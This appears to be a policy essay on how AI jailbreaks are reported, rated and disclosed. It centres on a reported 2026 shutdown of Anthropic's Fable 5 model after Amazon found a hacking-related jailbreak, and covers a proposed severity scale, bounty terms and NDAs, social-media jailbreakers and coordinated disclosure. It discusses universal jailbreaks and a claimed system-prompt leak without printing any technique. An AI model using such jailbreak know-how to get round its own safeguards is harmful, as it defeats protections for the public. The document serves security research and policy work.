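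Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she doesn't reliably side with AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her attacking the use of NDAs in bug reporting, and Anthropic requires NDAs in its weapons-related bounty programme. Her assessment is the best outside evidence about what Amazon found. But attackers can ask the same questions as defenders, and Anthropic can't yet tell them apart. It therefore blocks Fable 5 from much of the everyday work of security professionals, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into them.

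CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute had developed its own jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks by AI agents within days. That seems at least as serious as Amazon's technique, yet the US order followed Amazon's report. Who reported the problem, and their access to senior officials, may have mattered as much as the severity of the jailbreak.

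Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before the report. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it opened an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this influenced the order. The jailbreak was probably the trigger for the shutdown but not the only cause, so the next developer whose model has a similar flaw might get a milder response.

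### The reported Chinese use of the technique

The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish how the government had reached this view or what evidence it had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, and the company did not mention the suspicion in its June 30 review of the episode. This anonymously sourced suspicion is too weak to count as a known case of a state using a scarce jailbreak.

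If the claim is true, the group had the technique within three days of Fable 5's release. The group could plausibly have found it independently, since Moussouris thought the method consisted of ordinary security questions. If so, its use would also be hard to prove, because the group's requests would look much like a legitimate programmer's. Such early use would not be evidence of stockpiling, since the group would not have been saving the technique for a better model.

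### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it does, Fable 5 notifies the user and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic says Fable 5 may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes using Fable 5 to look for research papers about jailbreaks, which triggered the safeguards and caused Opus 4.8 to take over. This is one example, and an older classifier may have caused it, but it shows how the safeguards can get in the way of people who study them.

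CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its statement. If Anthropic represents CAISI's view correctly, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate.

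Anthropic's tests also raise doubts about how much the new classifier achieved. Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. If the technique was as limited as Anthropic believes, the classifier inconveniences programmers and gives the public almost no extra protection. The classifier is much more useful if the technique could also have unlocked something that Amazon did not try.

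### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos. In early July it published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

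An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain (G) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. It gets the highest score, 4, if the model works at the level of an expert or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
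- Breadth (B) is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation (W) is how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

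If G is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the scores:

S = G + B + W + D

The total determines a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it because the jailbroken model has found a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that the developer cannot quickly fix the jailbreak, or that an attacker could combine it with another unfixed jailbreak.

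*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless example of a well-known database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

A jailbreak's rating depends on when it is rated, as the Log4Shell example shows. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find that flaw would have had a high capability gain. It would have none now, because every security scanner detects the flaw, so it would be rated CJS-0 however easy or widely known the jailbreak was.

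By the same rule, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker, widely available models could do everything the technique unlocked. That rating would suit Anthropic, which led the drafting of the scale. US officials thought the technique unlocked dangerous abilities and would have scored it higher for capability gain, so the scale alone would not have settled the argument. But with the scale, both sides would have known to test whether available models could do the same work. Anthropic ran that test after the model was already offline.

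Developers have a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models, because a serious one damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want independent experts to be able to review a developer's rating. Resilient Cyber would prefer an outside body, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, to maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber's author has some stake in this suggestion, as a founding member of an OWASP project that is developing a rival scoring system.

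Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too much on any single score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's scale, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. But a CVSS score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system, and the US government has stopped using it to set federal agencies' patching priorities. A jailbreak rating could mislead people in the same way, because a technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot might be a disaster in an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

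### The CNAS proposal and a later scale

Four days before Anthropic announced its plan, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. It did not assign points to them. The two sets of axes overlap considerably:

| Anthropic's draft | Closest CNAS axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks | CNAS includes dangers other than hacking |
| Breadth | Universality | CNAS also considers whether a technique works in several domains, such as hacking and biological weapons |
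| Ease of weaponisation | None, though diffusion covers part of it | Anthropic scores the attacker's effort separately |
| Discoverability | Diffusion | CNAS asks how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique |
| None | Depth | CNAS asks whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task can let an agent carry out a whole attack, while one that works for only a single answer leaves most of the work to the attacker. Anthropic's draft might cover depth indirectly through capability gain or ease of weaponisation, but an assessor could overlook it.

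CNAS also wants the government to assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and decide when it was safe to tell the public. They would match the response to the risk, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. This would make it harder for a developer to play down a jailbreak, and for officials to shut down a model before anyone had measured the danger.

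However, it would also give an intelligence agency a steady supply of working jailbreaks, and CNAS does not propose a rule to stop the NSA from keeping or using them. If the developer learned of each jailbreak when the NSA did, the agency would gain little, because the developer could fix it. If the NSA could delay telling the developer, it could stockpile jailbreaks, and outside researchers would have reason to avoid the process.

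In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to CVSS and reports that it rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum's system probably builds on that draft.

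### What the scale implies for withholding

A jailbreak ideal for stockpiling would score high on capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation, and zero on discoverability. If it scored 3 on each of the first three axes, its total would be 9 while it was secret. If it then leaked and its discoverability score rose to 4, the total would be 13, even though the technique and the model had not changed.

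Giving a confidential jailbreak a low rating makes sense as a measure of present danger, since a technique known to one trusted researcher threatens fewer people than a public prompt. But the rating could be a poor guide to what a developer should fix first. A developer that postpones work on a jailbreak because of its low rating will have no repair ready if the technique leaks. EternalBlue would have scored zero for discoverability during the years the NSA kept it secret, until the Shadow Brokers published it. A developer could avoid this mistake by also scoring each jailbreak as if it were public, and using that score to decide how urgently to repair it.

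The discoverability score is also misleading when an attacker keeps the technique secret. A technique that took a state's team months to develop would score zero because other attackers could not easily obtain it, even though the team already has it. An assessor who learns that the team exists can correct for this by raising the final level, but until then the developer doesn't know there is a technique to rate.

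A saved jailbreak can become more severe without leaking if it also works on a more capable model. A technique that unlocks nothing useful today is rated CJS-0, but it could provide a high capability gain on next year's model. Free tools also improve, so the rating rises only if the guarded model's advantage over them grows.

A developer should therefore re-rate old jailbreaks whenever it releases a model, including minor ones it decided not to fix. The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, but it does not set a schedule for reassessment. Without one, a developer could leave a jailbreak unfixed because it was harmless on the model for which it was first reported.

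### Anthropic's open reporting programme

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking when it announced Fable 5's return. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the programme covers only Fable 5.

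Anthropic's weapons-related bounty, by contrast, pays researchers but requires them to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference more than risk does, because Anthropic needed to show the government that it had a credible process for handling jailbreaks.

The open programme removes two reasons for withholding a jailbreak: having nowhere to send it and being forbidden by contract to discuss it. It does little to attract someone who wants money, since even a few hundred dollars from a criminal buyer would be more than Anthropic offers. A researcher who needs to earn a living may also look for something other than jailbreaks.

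Reports to Anthropic are now more likely to reach the government. Anthropic promised to notify the relevant officials when it learns of significant jailbreaks, to let them test the resulting safeguards, and to take part in the cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on June 2. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Whether telling a government first speeds repair

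The Fable 5 case is weak evidence that a government can get a jailbreak fixed faster. Amazon had probably already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The model returned 19 days after the shutdown, while Anthropic had said in 2025 that it expected to fix many jailbreaks within ten days. Some of those 19 days went to negotiations and testing, so they do not show how long the technical work took. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after CAISI's testers reported them, without a government order.

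Political pressure may have affected whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak more than how quickly. The company considered the technique minor and does not expect its safeguards to block every low-risk request. Without the order, it might reasonably have decided that a fix was not worth the extra false alarms. The order also immediately stopped the public from using the technique on Fable 5, which no ordinary report could have done, but it stopped all legitimate use of the model too.

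Officials can only ask for a fix, restrict the model or warn others. Each official or company that learns of the jailbreak before it is fixed could also leak it. Going to the government first makes most sense when a developer has no working channel for reports or has ignored one, as SpaceXAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's. It is harder to justify when the developer is already investigating.

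### Whether fear of a shutdown encourages reporting

Developers now have a stronger reason to find jailbreaks before anyone else does, because a shutdown can cost far more than a bounty programme. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 led directly to Anthropic's open bounty programme and its promises to the government. Even after the shutdown, OpenAI disclosed in July, on the day it launched GPT-5.6, that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in the model.

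The same fear could make developers less candid. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A developer that expects officials to overreact could understate how far a jailbreak extends, or avoid finding out. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not want to cross the White House. That might make them cooperate, but it also gives them a reason to keep bad news from the White House.

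Outside researchers may hesitate to report a modest jailbreak to the government if doing so could take a model away from everyone who relies on it, possibly including their own colleagues. After the shutdown, some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted that they never got to use Fable 5. Researchers who expect a proportionate response have less reason to hesitate, which is one of the better arguments for agreeing on a severity scale in advance.

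A shutdown also gives a competitor a reason to withhold a jailbreak. A company that found one in a rival's model could wait to tell officials until the rival's next launch, when a suspension would do the most commercial damage. Since developers can't rule out every jailbreak, a determined rival would often have something to report. There is no evidence that any company did this to Anthropic. Amazon had a lot to lose, because it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

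The threat of a sudden shutdown gives an attacker another reason to use a jailbreak soon rather than save it, since the model it works on could become unavailable. A hostile state that mainly wanted to harm American AI companies might prefer to wait. It could hold a jailbreak until the most important American model was in wide use, then leak it in the hope that the government would shut the model down.

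## Independent researchers and company reporting rules

Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. He had written to a safety email address because the company's bug bounty excludes "model issues" and directs reports of them to that address.

He could not tell whether anyone had read the report or started a fix. A researcher with friends at the company could have asked them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts at developers to get their findings noticed. Even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which has such contacts, finds that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. When Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, their chief executive could raise it with the White House, but a researcher working alone depends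 on whatever reporting rules the developer has published.

### Which flaws companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting rules of 264 companies that make AI products. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard files that list websites' security contacts, and collected 168 policies. They then sorted the passages about AI flaws by type and by whether the company accepted reports. As a check, two of the researchers independently classified 100 passages and mostly agreed.

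They found that 96 companies, or 36%, had no public way to report a security flaw of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of a model's design or contents | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model | 10 | 4 |
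| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (answers the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that let an outsider take something from them or their customers. A jailbreak instead gives users a harmful answer they asked for. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because each one only "impacts a user's own session". That is reasonable for an offensive joke, but it makes little sense for instructions on building a weapon, because the weapon could harm people other than the user.

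Piao and colleagues divided the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how they handle AI flaws or give a separate address for reporting them. The 115 "silent" companies accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The 103 "restrictive" companies are the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse all reports about AI. A company can be proactive and still exclude jailbreaks, as Google does. The earliest change in the study's records dates from 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty.

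The 36% figure makes the leading AI developers look worse than they are. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. A company whose policy does not mention AI may also still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI flaws that its policy does not mention. The jailbreak counts come from only 11 mentions and stop in August 2025, so the largest developers' current rules are a better guide for someone who has just found a jailbreak.

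### The rules at five leading developers

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as AI agents that an attacker can hijack. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. The company handles some jailbreaks through private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign an NDA.

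OpenAI has since increased its rewards for other flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings in the company's main bug bounty could earn that amount from November. The maximum is more than three times what OpenAI offered in July for a universal jailbreak, so a researcher who can find either has good reason to look for software flaws.

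Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through several routes with different rules. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays accepted applicants for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. The maximum reward advertised in May 2026 was $35,000, less than the $45,000 given in the company's February risk report. Participants must sign an NDA. Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. The company's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks on Fable 5 pays nothing but is open to anyone and requires no NDA.

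Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak related to biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This seems too strong in Anthropic's case, because its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* had a form in January 2026 for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Anthropic did not ask people there to apply or sign an NDA, but it did not promise a reply either. The claim would be fairer if Anthropic had closed the form by the time Barton-Cooper and Gleave published in August.

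They also describe the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as covering all four kinds of weapon, but both companies test jailbreaks with questions about biology. A jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, which produced guidance on a chemical weapon, would earn the full reward only if it also worked on those questions.

Independent researchers have fewer ways to report jailbreaks to Google. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, exclude jailbreaks in a user's own session and refer people to a separate channel for problems with AI content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as illegal in their country, but neither tool let them describe the method used to get the answer. They report that Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its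 vulnerability programme.

The rules on publishing are less clear for people who use the informal routes. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, and promises never to restrict them from reporting to other affected companies. The policy invites people to email jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, so researchers can't be sure that its promises apply to jailbreaks.

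| Route for a jailbreak | Who can use it | NDA | Publishing or telling another developer | Who judges severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | The NDA covers all findings | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |
| Anthropic's email address | Anyone | None mentioned | Unclear | Anthropic |
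| Google's product feedback | Users of the product | None mentioned | Unclear | Google |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None mentioned | Unclear | SpaceXAI |
| Meta's vulnerability programme | Nobody, because it excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, reviewed their bug bounties and disclosure rules in its summer 2026 index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers more than reporting, which may explain why Google DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks.

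Researchers can also get paid through contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that opened in October with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. A contest may suit someone who was turned down for a private bounty program, but it is less useful to someone who already has a dangerous jailbreak that does not fit the contest's tasks.

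### Why developers limit jailbreak reports

Developers argue that jailbreaks are hard to fix. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI has argued that problems with a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the defender has seen a few examples. Anthropic's estimates partly support both sides. It expected to fix many jailbreaks within ten days but thought a fundamental weakness could take months. Even during a long repair, the developer can use a report of the jailbreak to search its records for people using it, or to decide whether a more capable model is ready for release.

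Reports are also hard to assess. Meta excludes some AI problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced", and a jailbreak that works once may fail on the next attempt. Sometimes only a specialist can tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. Developers must also find the serious reports among many poor ones. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, says that technology companies are receiving a flood of badly researched bug reports written with AI.

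OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least half the time. A developer could handle inconsistent jailbreak results with a similar threshold, rejecting reports that fall short without asking a specialist to read them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish grading rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply. A complete answer key for questions about weapons would be dangerous, so a public rubric would have to describe the required level of detail without giving the answers. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer would need a senior leader's approval to overrule the expert, and would count the decision in published statistics. The appeals process would discourage developers from protecting their reputations by giving low grades, but it would not help a researcher whose report nobody had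 read.

### What the NDAs protect

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs help keep working jailbreaks from attackers, but they argue that current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. One way to test this claim is to check whether an attacker could use what the NDAs stop researchers from saying.

Keeping the prompts and the model's harmful answers secret protects the public, because an attacker could use them. Even after a company fixes the weakness, the prompts are not safe to publish, because a close variant may still work, and the same technique may work on another company's model. The NDAs also protect the public by keeping the test questions secret and, in Anthropic's case, details of its classifiers.

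A researcher might want to disclose only that they found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in September. That would give attackers almost no help, but customers and governments would learn that the model had been vulnerable for six months. Anthropic's terms forbid such a disclosure without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a researcher could not publish the company's emails to show that it had dismissed a serious report.

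The NDAs can also leave the public less safe when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the terms do not clearly let a researcher warn the other developers. The first developer could warn them instead, since members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information. But outsiders don't know how often members share jailbreaks, and the researcher can't ensure that they do.

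Anthropic keeps more freedom for itself than it gives participants in its biology bounty. It can use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. When it finds flaws in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy allows it to publish details sooner if that would help defenders stop ongoing attacks. The bounty doesn't give participants that option.

Developers do publish some bad news about their safeguards. Anthropic admitted in February that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks that outsiders had reported privately, and OpenAI disclosed the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 on launch day. A broad NDA is also simpler to enforce than one that separates safe statements from dangerous ones, so its breadth doesn't prove that a company wants to hide its failures.

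Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore right that the NDAs are broader than public safety requires. It is harder to establish whether the NDAs protect reputations more than the public, because that depends partly on how often the companies refuse consent, which outsiders can't see. The narrower NDA they propose would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These changes would remove most of the protection for reputations with little loss of safety.

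Some researchers may refuse to sign the current NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, where one user wrote that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many people stay away, and Anthropic's programme has attracted more than 100 active participants a month. But the GPT-5.5 bounty promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, so anyone who came second would have been bound by the NDA with no guarantee of payment. The rule also gave anyone with a working jailbreak a reason to report it quickly instead of saving it.

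### Legal risks for researchers and developers

Researchers looking for a jailbreak usually have to ask a model for something that its terms of use forbid. Many companies offer people who look for ordinary security flaws a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't.

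A safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to sue over research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy doesn't cover testing the model. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and researchers lose the protection if they demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Google's abuse rules require testing to be lawful and contain no promise not to sue.

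Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer suing someone who reported a jailbreak. The risk of a lawsuit may be small, but a researcher without a lawyer can't easily judge it and can avoid it by staying silent. Developers could remove much of the doubt by extending their existing promises to anyone who reports a jailbreak privately and does not use it to cause harm. Each promise would bind only the company that made it, so a researcher who tested the same technique on several developers' models would need a promise from each.

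Developers also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. By this reasoning, a developer is legally safer if it never acknowledges a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism.

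The bill shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but it does not show that any developer has ignored a report for legal reasons. Ignoring a report could also increase a company's legal risk. Barton-Cooper has an automated reply from xAI, and if someone later used the same jailbreak to cause harm, a lawyer could argue that the company was warned and did nothing. Fear of lawsuits therefore better explains why a company doesn't invite reports than why it fails to answer one. An overworked safety team could explain the silence just as well.

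### Publishing on social media

Someone who can't or won't use these channels can publish the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers post their findings on X. Some want attention, while others want to retaliate against a company or force a quick fix. Ten months after Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, the two authors described the company's response but did not reveal the technique.

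The best-known jailbreaker who publishes is the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview, describes him as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security. He turned down Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge. According to the podcast's introduction, he refuses to "lobotomize" models in the name of safety. Better pay or a narrower NDA might persuade researchers who dislike the current terms to report privately, but would be less likely to persuade those who object to the safeguards themselves.

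Developers have responded to him in different ways. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, he posted a working jailbreak within hours. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* reports that anyone could copy and paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. The post also gave OpenAI everything it needed to fix the safeguards.

In June 2026 Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that this time the developer, Anthropic, did not accept his posts as proof of a real jailbreak. He also posted what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Even if it was genuine, it probably mattered little, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not consider revealing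 them a security risk.

A public dispute like this is hard to settle because the finder would have to publish the dangerous help to prove that a jailbreak gets a model to give it, and the developer might have to reveal how its safeguards work to refute the claim. An outside expert could examine the evidence in private, as Katie Moussouris did with Amazon's report.

The publicity also confused later accounts of the Fable 5 shutdown. 0DIN blamed the shutdown on Pliny's post, but Axios and Fortune, in detailed accounts, trace it to Amazon's report. Pliny's case is therefore poor evidence that a social media post can get a model withdrawn.

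Publishing a jailbreak usually shortens the time it works, because the developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else. On the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, working jailbreaks typically lasted a few days to a week. But many more people can use a public jailbreak while it works. If 1,000 people use one for a week, they have 7,000 person-days of access, compared with 365 for one person who keeps a jailbreak secret for a year.

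The larger total is not always more dangerous, because a non-expert who needs months of help with a biological weapon could gain more from a year of secret access than from a week of public access.

Publishing a jailbreak can also make a developer take it more seriously, because public techniques score higher than confidential ones on Anthropic's draft severity scale. A researcher whose private report went unanswered could therefore raise the rating by posting the technique. Developers can weaken that incentive by answering private reports promptly and telling the researcher when to expect a fix.

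An attacker who has been saving a jailbreak can lose it when someone else publishes it. A private report has the same effect if the developer acts on it, and it doesn't first give the technique to thousands of other people.

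## Coordinated disclosure applied to AI

People who found software flaws once depended on each maker's goodwill, as people who find jailbreaks still do. Software now has neutral coordinators and fixed deadlines, and several groups are trying to build the same for AI. Much of the software procedure would work for jailbreaks. But it depends on the maker being able to finish a repair and the finder then being able to publish the details safely, and neither is certain with a jailbreak.

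### How software reached its present rules

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened in 1988, soon after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It passed reports of flaws privately to software makers and published advisories once fixes were ready. Some researchers grew impatient because a maker with no deadline could leave a flaw open for years. They turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Makers objected that this helped attackers before users could protect themselves. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gives the maker time to work on a fix before the flaw is published but doesn't let the maker keep it secret forever.

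Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it whether or not a fix exists. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy when Apple and Microsoft missed the deadline and the team published their flaws. Google then added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a patch. Security Magazine reported that by 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported to them within 90 days. Makers know that Google will publish, so they may not fix flaws as quickly for a less prominent finder.

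Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero now waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also names the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

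Deadlines are getting shorter as AI finds flaws faster. For reports sent on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lowers the target from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. If a maker doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

Some open-source developers wonder whether embargoes are still useful. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as trivially easy for others to find. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depends on the cost of the search. A flaw that a small model can find on a home computer won't stay secret for long, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find might. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's software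 broke two leading models for less than $300 each. An embargo achieves little for a jailbreak that cheap to find, but much more for one that took an expert months.

When one flaw affects many products, CERT/CC contacts all the makers it can identify, using a platform called VINCE. It then publishes a note that lists the makers and their responses.

### Following one jailbreak through the steps

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three companies. Two of the companies host their models, and the third lets anyone download its model. The researcher sends a report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

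| Step | With a software flaw | Does it suit a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The finder names the product and version and describes the flaw | Yes, with more detail about the model |
| Reproduction | The coordinator or maker repeats the attack | Yes, but a single attempt proves little |
| Severity | The parties judge how dangerous the flaw is | Yes, but separately for each model |
| Notification | The coordinator tells every affected maker | Yes |
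| Embargo | Everyone stays silent for an agreed period | For hosted models, but not for downloaded copies |
| Fix | The maker releases a patch | Partly, because variants may still work |
| Publication | The finder publishes the technical details | Only a general account is likely to be safe |

*FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need each report to include the model's name and version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a software interface or another company's product. Most existing reporting forms don't ask for all of this. The researcher may also need a second form to reach the US government. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA decided that after November 17, 2026 it would accept reports only through its own new platform.

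Reproducing a jailbreak takes repeated attempts. If it works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a company that tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time and may wrongly dismiss the report. With ten attempts, that chance falls to 3%. An attacker who makes ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher should therefore report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

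The three companies may reasonably give the jailbreak different severity ratings, because the most capable model has the most dangerous help to give.

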